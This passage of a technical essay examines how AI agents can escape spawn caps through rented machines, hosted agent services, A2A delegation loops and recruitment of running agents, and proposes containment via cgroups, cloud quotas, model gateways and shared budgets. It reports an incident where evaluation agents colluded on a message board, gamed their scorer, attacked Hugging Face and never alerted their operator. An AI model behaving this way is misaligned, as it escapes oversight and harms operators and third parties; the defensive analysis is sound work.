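The simulations don't show how a real provider would respond. It may check a payment card, limit what a new account can rent, or suspend an account that suddenly orders fifty machines. An agent that handles a simulated sign-up page well may still fail the first of these checks. But AWS let the DN42 agent duplicate its stack repeatedly on an existing account, so providers may check established customers much less strictly than new ones.

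The untested sign-up steps matter little if an operator has given an agent a working cloud key. The agent then only needs to send a valid request and install an agent framework on the new machine. It is still unknown how often agents would do this during ordinary work, or how many machines they would start. The DN42 case is one incident, and it became public because the agent asked strangers for help.

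## Handing work to agents that others run

An agent that rents a machine still has to install a framework on it and supply a model. It can skip both steps by sending the task to a company that already runs agents. To do this, it needs an account with the company and a way to send requests over the internet. The company then decides how many agents will work on the task.

### One request to a hosted service

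Devin is a coding agent hosted by Cognition. People can give it tasks through a website or a chat program, and other programs can send it tasks directly. A program's request includes a credential for the customer's organization, a prompt describing the work and, optionally, a spending limit in ACUs, Cognition's unit of computing use. The reply contains a session ID and a web address where the caller can later find the session's status and any code changes Devin has proposed. The caller's framework records one ordinary tool call, so R, the number of agents its orchestrator counts, stays the same.

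When it makes sense, Devin splits a large task among "managed Devins", each running in its own session. For hard design problems, Cognition recommends a prompt that asks one coordinating session to launch three managed Devins and compare their solutions. That single request adds four agents to N, the number actually at work. Cognition suggests sending such requests from automated build systems and lets the caller approve the child sessions in advance, so there may be nobody watching when they start.

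A caller can find out how many sessions worked on its task, because the session's record can list its child sessions. The record also gives the ACUs consumed. On Cognition's Teams plans, the extra charge shown for a session is easy to misread because it excludes what the session's children spent. A framework could add the listed children to its own count, but current spawn caps don't seem to include them.

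### The Agent2Agent protocol

Devin's request format works only with Devin. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a shared format that lets an agent hand a task to any other agent that supports it, whoever runs that agent. Google published it in April 2025. Google donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists AWS, Microsoft and Salesforce among A2A's supporters.

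The caller reads the remote agent's card, a file that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The caller then sends a message, such as a request to plan a drive to the airport without tolls. The remote agent usually creates a task, gives it an ID, and reports its state until the work is complete. It returns the output, called an artifact, with the task.

An agent that hands work to a remote agent learns almost nothing about how the work was done, including how many agents did it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this "opaque execution" a guiding principle because companies want to cooperate without revealing their tools or plans.

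No standard field in the request carries a depth count, a budget or a maximum number of agents. A message has IDs, the sender's role, content, references to related tasks and free-form metadata. Google Cloud's *Task* page lists six fields for a task: ID, context ID, status, artifacts, history and metadata. For a simple request, the remote agent may reply with a plain message instead of creating a task, which leaves the caller with no task ID to query.

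The caller may also be unable to stop the work. Under the A2A Protocol specification, a server that receives a cancellation request tries to stop the task but may not succeed. If the remote agent has already passed part of the work to a third company, the original caller doesn't have the ID it would need to cancel that part.

### Ten requests, two hundred agents

Suppose an operator caps an agent at 5 subagents and asks it to update ten old programs. The agent sends each program to an outside service that may use up to 20 agents per task. The framework records ten tool calls and no subagents, although the service could use as many as 200 agents (10 × 20) in total.

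If the agent also started its 5 subagents, and all six sent ten requests each, there would be 60 requests. R would be 5, and N could reach 5 + 60 × 20 = 1,205.

The bill might not show how many agents the service used either. A2A doesn't cover payment, as Ghumare notes, so the service can charge however it likes. A fixed price per task is the same however many agents do the work. A metered price is more informative, but 20 agents working for an hour could cost the same as one agent working for 20 hours.

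How much this matters depends on why the operator set the cap. If the aim was to keep a laptop from slowing down, the 200 agents are harmless, because they run on somebody else's computers. If the aim was to limit spending or the number of agents that can change the company's code at once, the cap has failed.

### A loop between two providers

The outside service may also have accounts with other services. Suppose an agent at the outside service, Alder, passes part of a task to a second service, Birch. An agent at Birch then decides that the job needs the kind of work Alder sells, and sends it back to Alder.

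| Sender | Receiver | New task ID | Account the receiver sees |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Caller | Alder | A1 | The caller's |
| Alder | Birch | B1 | Alder's |
| Birch | Alder | A2 | Birch's |
| Alder | Birch | B2 | Alder's |

Each agent that receives a task creates a new ID for it. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes this in software that links agents. The agent in the middle records which incoming task led to which outgoing one, and the original client never sees the IDs used further down the chain.

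Alder's records therefore show that A1 led to B1 and that A2 led to B2, but only Birch's records show that B1 led to A2. Without that link, Alder seems to have two customers who each sent it one job. Birch can't see that A2 led to B2, so B1 and B2 look to it like separate jobs from Alder. Neither company's records show a loop.

Birch could notice that it is sending Alder's work back to Alder. This wouldn't prove there is a loop, since two companies can have good reasons to buy from each other. A rule against sending work back to the company it came from would also fail if the work went through a third company. An agent at Alder might recognize the wording of the task, though each agent along the way may have rewritten it.

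If Alder uses up to 20 agents per task, Birch uses one, and they pass a job back and forth, up to 5 × 20 + 4 = 104 agents have worked on it by the fifth time it reaches Alder. If two agents at Alder delegate each time instead of one, the number of jobs doubles on every round trip. By the fifth time work reaches Alder, Alder has handled 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 tasks and Birch has handled 30, for a total of up to 31 × 20 + 30 = 650 agents, even though Alder has never used more than 20 on a single task.

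The internet solved a similar problem by giving every packet of data a hop limit. Each router lowers the limit by one and discards the packet when the limit reaches zero, so a packet can't circle forever. An A2A extension could add a similar depth count, since Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A2A Extensions* that extensions can add requirements that remote agents should support.

A depth count would end the loop, but it wouldn't stop the caller from sending ten requests or the service from using 20 agents on each. A shared allowance would cap the total. If the caller had an allowance of 50 agents and gave each request 5, a service that used 4 of its 5 could pass on only 1. Either scheme depends on every provider along the way passing on accurate numbers, which is hard to check because callers can't see how a provider carries out a request.

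The closest existing aid is a trace ID, an identifier that stays the same along a chain of requests. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends that clients and servers pass it on. If they did, A2 would arrive at Alder with the same trace ID as A1, and Alder could recognize that both came from the same chain. But the recommendation is for monitoring and doesn't call for servers to refuse anything. The connection is also lost if any company in the chain starts a new trace.

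### Running one's own agent on someone else's platform

A company can also host an agent that a customer designed. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, described in *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the customer defines the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent on its own infrastructure. An agent with an account there could set up another agent much like itself without renting a machine or installing anything.

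The service has its own limits on spawning agents. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a hosted agent can delegate only one level down, and a session can have at most 25 child threads (agent conversations) at a time. This limit includes idle threads but not threads in dynamic workflows, which are on by default, so a session may contain many more than 25 threads.

The limit of 25 also applies to each session separately. Unless the account also limits sessions, ten sessions could have 10 lead agents and 250 children, or 260 agents before any workflows. The framework that sent the ten requests would count none of these agents.

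Anthropic sends the caller an event for every new thread, along with running totals of usage, so the operator can at least count the threads. The caller can also set a budget for the whole session, including workflows, but only when it creates the session. Workflow runs pause when spending reaches the budget.

| Service | Limit the caller can attach | What the caller can learn about the agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
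| Devin | Optional spending limit | IDs of child sessions, computing used |
| Managed Agents | Optional session budget | Every thread, running totals of usage |
| A2A | No standard field | Task status and output |

Some platforms have limits so high that they hardly matter. Cloudflare's *Limits* allows "tens of millions+" of agents to run at once on one account. An agent on Cloudflare is a small hosted program with its own storage and doesn't have to call a model. The figure therefore isn't a possible value of N, but it means an operator can't assume the platform's cap will be anywhere near 20.

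### Recruiting agents that are already running

An agent can also get help without starting new agents, by persuading ones that are already running. The largest known case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had launched for cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that the agents unexpectedly began communicating with one another.

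Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed six days of agents' work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up on 8 July, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent joined quickly.

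The agent that founded the board passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes the newer agent as a "better-resourced successor". The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The successor also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks.

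Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 of the 1,200 agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. If the sample was representative, about 360 of the agents had received such work, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from roughly 180 to 590. Most of the coordinator's assignments concerned a wider effort to fool the evaluation's automated scorer. The attack grew out of that effort, and other agents played leading parts in it.

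None of this breached a spawn cap, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. Even a cap of zero subagents per agent would have allowed the entire collaboration. N was zero before the agents made contact, since people had given each agent its task. An agent began to count toward N when it took up work that another agent had requested, even though the number of agents running stayed the same.

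The size of the group depended on how many agents OpenAI launched and how long they ran. Many more joined as OpenAI launched new sets on 10 and 11 July. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to the runs ending and partly to a lack of useful results. A smaller launch or a shorter time limit would probably have kept the group smaller.

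A list of launched agents would not have shown which ones were working together. OpenAI's staff had come across an earlier message board in late June, but OpenAI says the board's significance wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI detected suspicious activity from the July group on 19 July, 11 days after the new board appeared. According to Axios, investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

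The counts are estimates, because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the messages, and Axios reports that these tools sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes. It is also hard to tell how often agents in ordinary use would organize like this, because OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the tests and most of the activity came from a research prototype that it didn't intend to release. All the agents belonged to one operator, so the incident doesn't show agents recruiting another company's agents.

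### What a provider's limits cover

Outside agents are still subject to limits, because every provider sets its own and checks who its customers are. For many operators, those limits will matter more than the cap in their framework. Cognition can suspend a Devin session when a user or an organization exceeds its usage limit. Its budgets feature, still in beta, lets a large customer set one limit for the account, with shared pools for teams and limits for individual users inside it. An operator who gives an agent one Cognition credential and a firm budget limits what the agent can spend on Devin, however many child sessions it opens.

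These limits apply to each account. If an agent can use k accounts, and the providers allow at most L₁, L₂, ..., Lₖ agents on them at once, the most it can have working through those accounts is

L₁ + L₂ + ... + Lₖ

If three providers limit an agent to 50, 100 and 200 spawned agents, the total is 350. No provider enforces that total, because each sees only its own customers' accounts. The total rises whenever a provider raises its limit or the operator gives the agent another credential.

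The sum leaves out any work that a provider passes on under its own account. In the loop example, only task A1 counts against the caller's limit at Alder, and A2 counts against Birch's. Alder's limit on Birch's account would eventually stop the loop. But that account presumably carries work for all of Birch's customers, so Alder would have to set the limit high, and reaching it would interrupt the other customers' jobs.

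Identity checks have a similar gap. A2A lets a company sign its agent's card so that callers can check that nobody has altered it, but Ghumare points out that they still have to decide whether to trust the organization that signed it. A provider can tell from a login which account sent a request. In the loop, Alder identified Birch correctly every time, but it couldn't know that Birch's task had begun with one of Alder's own customers.

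Checks at sign-up are more useful because they make it harder for an agent to open new accounts. Every model that AISI tested on RepliBench in 2025 failed the simulated identity check, although newer models may do better. As long as agents fail such checks, people will have opened most of the accounts they can use, and an operator can estimate the sum by listing the credentials the agent can reach. That estimate wouldn't cover recruited agents, which run on accounts that somebody else pays for.

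## Limits that hold outside the framework

Every agent needs a process to run in, a machine, a credential and access to a model. The operating system's kernel provides the process, and whoever controls the machine and the accounts provides the rest. Each provider can refuse a request whichever tool it came from, so a limit set there covers the shell as well as the spawning tool. But these limits are set in processes, processors or tokens, so an operator who wants to limit the number of agents has to convert that number into those units.

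### Processes on one machine

Linux can put a process and everything it starts into a control group and limit what the whole group uses. As Heo (2015) explains in *Control Group v2*, a new process begins in its parent's group. If an agent opens a second session from its shell and that session opens a third, all three are in the same group. Once the group reaches its process limit, the kernel prevents it from starting another and returns an error to the program that tried.

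The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* gives an example in which a group is limited to two processes, enough for a shell and one command. A line that needs two commands at once fails, even after the shell moves into a subgroup with no limit of its own, which is the default for new groups. It fails there because the parent group's count includes processes in its subgroups.

A process also stays in its control group when its parent exits. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code reported a background task as stopped, but the task's process had survived under a new parent. A control group would have helped, because the process would still have been in it. *AgentCgroup* (2026), which applies control groups to coding agents, notes that an operator can freeze or kill everything in a group, even while its processes are starting new ones.

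An ordinary user can't raise the limit. According to Heo, an administrator can let a less privileged user divide a group into subgroups, but that user can't move processes out or escape the parent group's limits. An agent with administrator rights on the machine could change the limit, so the operator shouldn't give it those rights.

The kernel's process limit also counts threads, the separate lines of execution inside a process. A program with 12 threads counts as 12, so a limit of 240 allows 20 copies of it. That would restrain an agent that keeps opening a ready-made agent program, but not a script that runs 500 agent loops in one thread, which is possible because each loop mostly waits for the provider. A memory limit wouldn't help much either, because a conversation of 200,000 tokens is only about a megabyte of text.

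Web servers had the same problem long before agents did. In *Resource Containers*, Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999) argued that the process was the wrong unit for allocating a machine's resources, because one server process could manage hundreds or even thousands of connections.

A process limit also misses anything that a program outside the group starts on the agent's behalf. For example, when an agent schedules a job, the operating system's job scheduler starts it as its own child process, outside the agent's group. An operator can fix this by running the agent in a container with its own scheduler and limiting the whole container, but that limit still wouldn't cover agents on other machines.

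### Machines and identities in the cloud

Cloud providers set quotas on what an account can rent. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* describes a quota on the total number of virtual processors (vCPUs) in the machines an account is running in one region. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the default is 5 vCPUs for standard machines and 0 for the families with graphics processors. A request that would exceed the quota fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*.

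The DN42 agent's machines had 48 vCPUs each, so one stack of five needed 240, and a duplicate stack brought the total to 480. A quota of 5 vCPUs would have blocked the first machine, so the operator's account must have had a much higher one.

However, customers can request higher quotas, and AWS also raises them automatically as usage grows, so a slowly growing fleet might raise its own quota. Each region has a separate quota, so an account with 5 vCPUs in each of ten regions can run 50 in total. The vCPU count is also a poor measure of how many agents can run if their model is hosted elsewhere, because even five vCPUs could serve hundreds of agent loops. The quota of zero for graphics processors is probably more useful, since it keeps an agent from running a large model on the machines it rents.

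A cloud credential may also let its holder create new identities, each with its own credentials. AWS lets an administrator attach a permissions boundary to an identity, which caps what the identity's own permissions can allow. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of an administrator, María, who lets Zhang create users only if he gives each one a boundary she wrote, which he can't edit or remove. AWS rejects his request when he forgets to attach the boundary. Nikhil, a user Zhang creates with the boundary attached, can't create other users even though Zhang gives him full permissions over identities, because the boundary doesn't allow it.

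The boundary doesn't limit how many users an agent in Zhang's place could create, though none of those users could create more. The vCPU quota does limit what they can rent, because it applies to the whole account, so a hundred users in one account would share the same 5 vCPUs.

In AWS's example, Zhang can create a user with access to storage that he can't open himself, and AWS warns that María is in effect trusting him with that storage. An agent might gain access in the same way, so the identities it creates need a boundary at least as narrow as its own. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which each agent in a chain gets only the permissions that its parent has and its role needs. Software outside the agent determines those permissions.

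Some resources also have their own list of who may use them, and that list can grant access that a user's boundary doesn't. If a stored secret's list includes Nikhil, he can read the secret even though his boundary never mentions secrets, and the secret might be a key to a model service. An explicit denial blocks this access because AWS always gives denials priority.

An organization can block actions in many accounts at once. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that these policies apply to every user and role in the organization's member accounts, including administrators with full permissions and the root user. They don't apply to the organization's management account, to roles that AWS's own services use, or to users from outside accounts. An agent should therefore have its own member account and no credentials for the management account.

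Schmidt, the consultant in InfoQ's report, recommends using these rules to deny expensive machine families. That would have stopped the DN42 agent's 48-processor machines but not a large number of small ones, so the operator needs the quota too.

### What a credential allows

A credential's scope is the list of actions it permits, and the service that accepts the credential enforces that scope. An agent can widen the scope only if the credential lets the agent change permissions or issue other credentials.

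InfoQ advises operators to use short-lived tokens and to permit only the models an application calls. It argues that existing controls would have blocked the requests behind both the DN42 incident and the agency's $14,000 bill. This is plausible for the DN42 incident but seems too strong for the agency, because thieves with a key restricted to Haiku could still have bought Haiku calls, though they would presumably have spent less.

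A token's short life limits how long a thief can use it. A thief running up charges of $14,000 a day would spend about $583 before a one-hour token expired. Expiry does little to restrain the agent the token was issued to, because the operator's software keeps renewing it. It also doesn't shut down machines that are already running. It does restrain a copy of the agent on another server if the copy can't get renewals.

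Expiry doesn't limit an agent's access if its credential can create a longer-lasting one. María's boundary lets every new user manage their own access keys, which work until somebody removes them. This is convenient for a person, but an agent with the same permission could use an hour of access to create a key that works for months.

Giving each subagent a narrower credential than its parent's would help, and AWS supports this for temporary credentials. Some frameworks make this difficult. In OpenClaw, every agent can fall back on shared logins and no setting turns this off, so a subagent with its own restricted login can still use the shared ones.

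### Network rules

A firewall outside the agent's container can block every connection except those to listed services. The agent then can't reach agent services, model providers or cloud companies that aren't on the list. It can't change the list if it has no access to the firewall's settings.

The rule has to apply to processes rather than to one tool. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether an address was internal, but shell commands did not. They also recommend checking the address at the moment of connection. An attacker who controls a domain name can point it to a harmless address during an earlier check and to a forbidden one afterward.

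A list of allowed services can't separate good uses of a service from bad ones. If the list includes a model provider, a simple firewall will pass requests made with a stolen key as well as those made with the operator's key, because both go to the same address. If it includes a code-sharing site that runs an agent on every proposed change, the operator's agent can start more agents by proposing changes. Rented machines also have their own network connections, so the operator has to set the same rules in the cloud account and deny the agent permission to change them.

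### One gateway for every model request

A model gateway is a service that all requests to a model must pass through. It holds the provider's API key, counts tokens and refuses requests over its limit. Because every working agent needs a model, one token limit at the gateway can cover agents started from the spawning tool, the shell, a scheduler or a rented machine.

Let T be the number of tokens the gateway allows per minute, and let t be the fewest tokens per minute that a working agent uses. Then N agents use at least N × t tokens per minute, which can't exceed T, so

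N ≤ T / t

An agent normally sends its whole conversation with each request, so an agent with a 25,000-token conversation that makes two requests a minute uses about 50,000 tokens a minute. A limit of 2,000,000 tokens a minute allows at most 40 such agents to be active at once, regardless of which agent spawned which.

The gateway enforces T, but t is only an estimate. An agent that has a 20,000-token conversation and makes one request every ten minutes uses 2,000 tokens a minute, and the gateway could serve 1,000 such agents. An agent waiting for a long test run uses no tokens.

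The gateway could require each agent to reserve 50,000 tokens a minute before its first request, which would allow exactly 40 reservations. Two agents could still share a reservation and each work at half speed, so this would limit the amount of model work to what 40 agents can do at full speed.

The gateway is more dependable as a limit on spending. A cap of 2,000,000 tokens a minute limits agents to 2.88 billion tokens a day, which would cost $5,760 at an average price of $2 per million. The gateway can refuse a request immediately, whereas a cloud budget relies on delayed billing data.

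These limits hold only if agents have no other way to reach a model. A second provider with the same allowance would raise the limit from 40 to 80. A leaked key is worse, since the operator may not know its allowance. In the agency's case, the thieves called the models with the agency's keys, and those calls wouldn't have passed through a gateway in front of its chatbot. If only the gateway has the key, an agent or a thief has fewer places to find it.

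An agent could also run an open-weight model on rented hardware. Four machines that each process 500,000 tokens a minute would match the gateway's 2,000,000 and could support another 40 agents. AWS's default quota of zero for graphics processors would block this in accounts that still have it, but it wouldn't affect machines rented from another company. Outside agent services also bypass the gateway, because they pay for their own models.

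Li and colleagues want token budgets and other quotas for agents enforced at the tool boundary, where the framework carries out tool calls. A gateway seems a better place to enforce token budgets. A script that makes 10,000 model requests may pass through the tool boundary as one shell command, but each request passes through the gateway separately.

### A budget that children share

A budget limits the total amount agents use, whereas a rate limit only restricts how fast they work. When agents delegate, that total depends on whether each child gets a new budget or shares its parent's. OpenClaw gives every nested orchestrator new execution slots, which is why its default tree can reach 3,905 subagents. If a framework also gave each subagent a new budget of 100,000 tokens, the tree could use 390.5 million tokens. If children share their parent's budget instead, adding more of them doesn't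 raise the total.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for any tree of agents. The rule is that an agent's own use, plus the budgets it gives its children, must never exceed its own budget:

own use + sum of children's budgets ≤ own budget

An agent without children stays within its budget, so the combined use of its parent and all the parent's children stays within the parent's budget. The same holds for each higher layer up to the root. The whole tree therefore can't use more than the root's budget, however often agents retry.

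Suppose the root and all its subagents share 1,000,000 tokens. Dividing them evenly among 3,906 agents (the root and OpenClaw's 3,905) gives each one 256 tokens, too few for most agents to read their instructions. If every agent needs at least 10,000 tokens to begin work, no more than 100 can start. The loop that starts one subagent after another all night also stops when the tokens run out.

Software can get even this simple arithmetic wrong. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents, a parent agent that delegates gives part of its budget to its child. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tokens could give a child −50 and end up with 150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

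Failures between machines are harder to handle. Suppose a parent with 100 tokens lends a child 60, and the child spends 50 before its machine crashes. If the parent then takes back the full 60, it has 100 again, and total spending could reach 150. The total could also grow if a message returning unused tokens arrived twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) aims to keep the total fixed in such cases. It also notes that an earlier system, Agent Contracts, checks budgets between actions, so one long model call can overspend before the next check. Concordat reduces this problem by limiting each response to the tokens that remain.

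Strict division can leave one child without tokens while another holds tokens it doesn't need. *L3M* (2026) treats a child's budget as a loan that can't exceed what the parent has left and is returned when the child retires. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, also subtracts every subagent's spending from its parent's budget. It requires a person to approve each new subagent, which would be tedious in a system that starts hundreds.

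The idea is much older than language models. KeyKOS, an operating system begun in 1975, had to serve competing customers on one computer and bill them accurately. As Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues describe in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, every running process needed a key to a meter, which held an amount of processor time. The holder of a key could divide the meter into smaller ones. Similarly, a department that bought a megabyte of storage got a bank of 256 4-kilobyte pages, which it could divide but not enlarge.

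*Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) says that a process's use of time counted against its own meter and every meter above it. When a meter reached zero, the process stopped without losing its data, and could resume if someone added time. Programs could copy keys freely without harm because two copies of a key led to the same meter. If a budget is stored as an ordinary number instead, two agents that each copy "100,000 tokens left" may each use the full amount.

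Banga and colleagues applied shared limits to web servers. They tested a system that divided processor time equally among processes, with a server that started separate programs to build some pages. Each new program received its own share of processor time, so with four running, the main server got only 40 percent of the processor and its output of ordinary pages fell to 44 percent of the maximum.

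Banga and colleagues' remedy, the resource container, holds the resources for one activity, however many processes or threads carry it out. Containers can be nested, and a parent limits the total for its children. An administrator could therefore cap the total resources used by the page-building programs without limiting the number of programs. One weakness was that a process could move a container to a different parent or leave it with none, and they didn't work out who should be allowed to do this. Linux control groups now restrict such moves.

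The gateway should record how many tokens agents use. If the framework keeps this record instead, it can miss tokens an agent uses by calling a model from the shell.

### One agent with all three routes

Suppose a team has an agent that maintains an online shop. It runs tests in a shell, rents machines to see how the site handles heavy traffic, and sends large rewrites to Devin. The team could set these limits:

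- The agent's container has its own scheduler and a limit of 300 processes and threads. A firewall allows connections only to the gateway, AWS and Devin.
- The agent has its own AWS member account, with a quota of 16 vCPUs in one region. Organization-wide rules deny other regions, large machines, graphics processors, AWS's model service, new users and keys, and changes to quotas or firewalls. Its credential lasts an hour, and rented machines have the same firewall as the container.
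- The gateway allows 2,000,000 tokens a minute and 100,000,000 for the whole run, shared by every agent.
- The Devin credential belongs to an account with a firm budget.

The agent could rent up to eight machines with 2 vCPUs each and run agents on all of them. Those agents would share the gateway's allowance with any agents in the container, so about 40 in total could work at full speed. At that rate, the run would use up its token budget in 50 minutes. Devin's agents are in addition to the 40, and the team can limit their cost but not their number.

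| Route | Limits that apply | What remains open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sessions opened from the shell | Process limit, gateway | Many slow agents in one process |
| Agents that start later | Container's process limit, gateway, token budget | Jobs scheduled on an outside service |
| Agents on rented machines | vCPU quota, AWS denials, gateway | Many slow agents within 16 vCPUs |
| New cloud identities | AWS denials | Identities in accounts outside the organization |
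| A model on rented hardware | Denial of graphics processors | Small models on ordinary processors |
| Outside agent service | Firewall, Devin budget | The number of agents Devin uses |
| Leaked model key | Firewall | Use from machines the team doesn't control |
| Recruited agents | Firewall, in part | Agents reachable through AWS or Devin |

Limits like these will sometimes block legitimate work. A large build may need more than 300 threads, and a realistic traffic test may need more than 16 vCPUs. AWS warns that organization-wide denials can lock people out of services they need, and advises testing them on a few accounts first. At the gateway, an unwanted agent can also use tokens that the main task needs, which slows everything down.

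Still, the restrictions can leave room for useful work. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran in Li and colleagues' containers, whose only outside connection was a relay to one model. AWS's security blog describes developers who can keep creating roles for their programs as long as they attach a boundary. An operator can also make a limit less disruptive by pausing agents when they reach it, as KeyKOS did with processes, and letting a person raise the limit. But people tired of interruptions may set every limit so high that it never applies.

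These limits mostly restrict resources rather than the number of agents, so a thousand slow agents can fit within an allowance meant for 40. This hardly matters to an operator worried about cost, because it is the tokens and machines that cost money. If the team is worried about too many agents changing the shop's code at once, it can limit how many changes the code repository accepts.

The gateway's log could help an operator find out whether agents have been multiplying. Requests usually include the conversation so far, so the operator can estimate how many separate conversations are under way. The estimate would miss agents that use another model, and it might count an agent twice if the agent shortens its conversation partway through.
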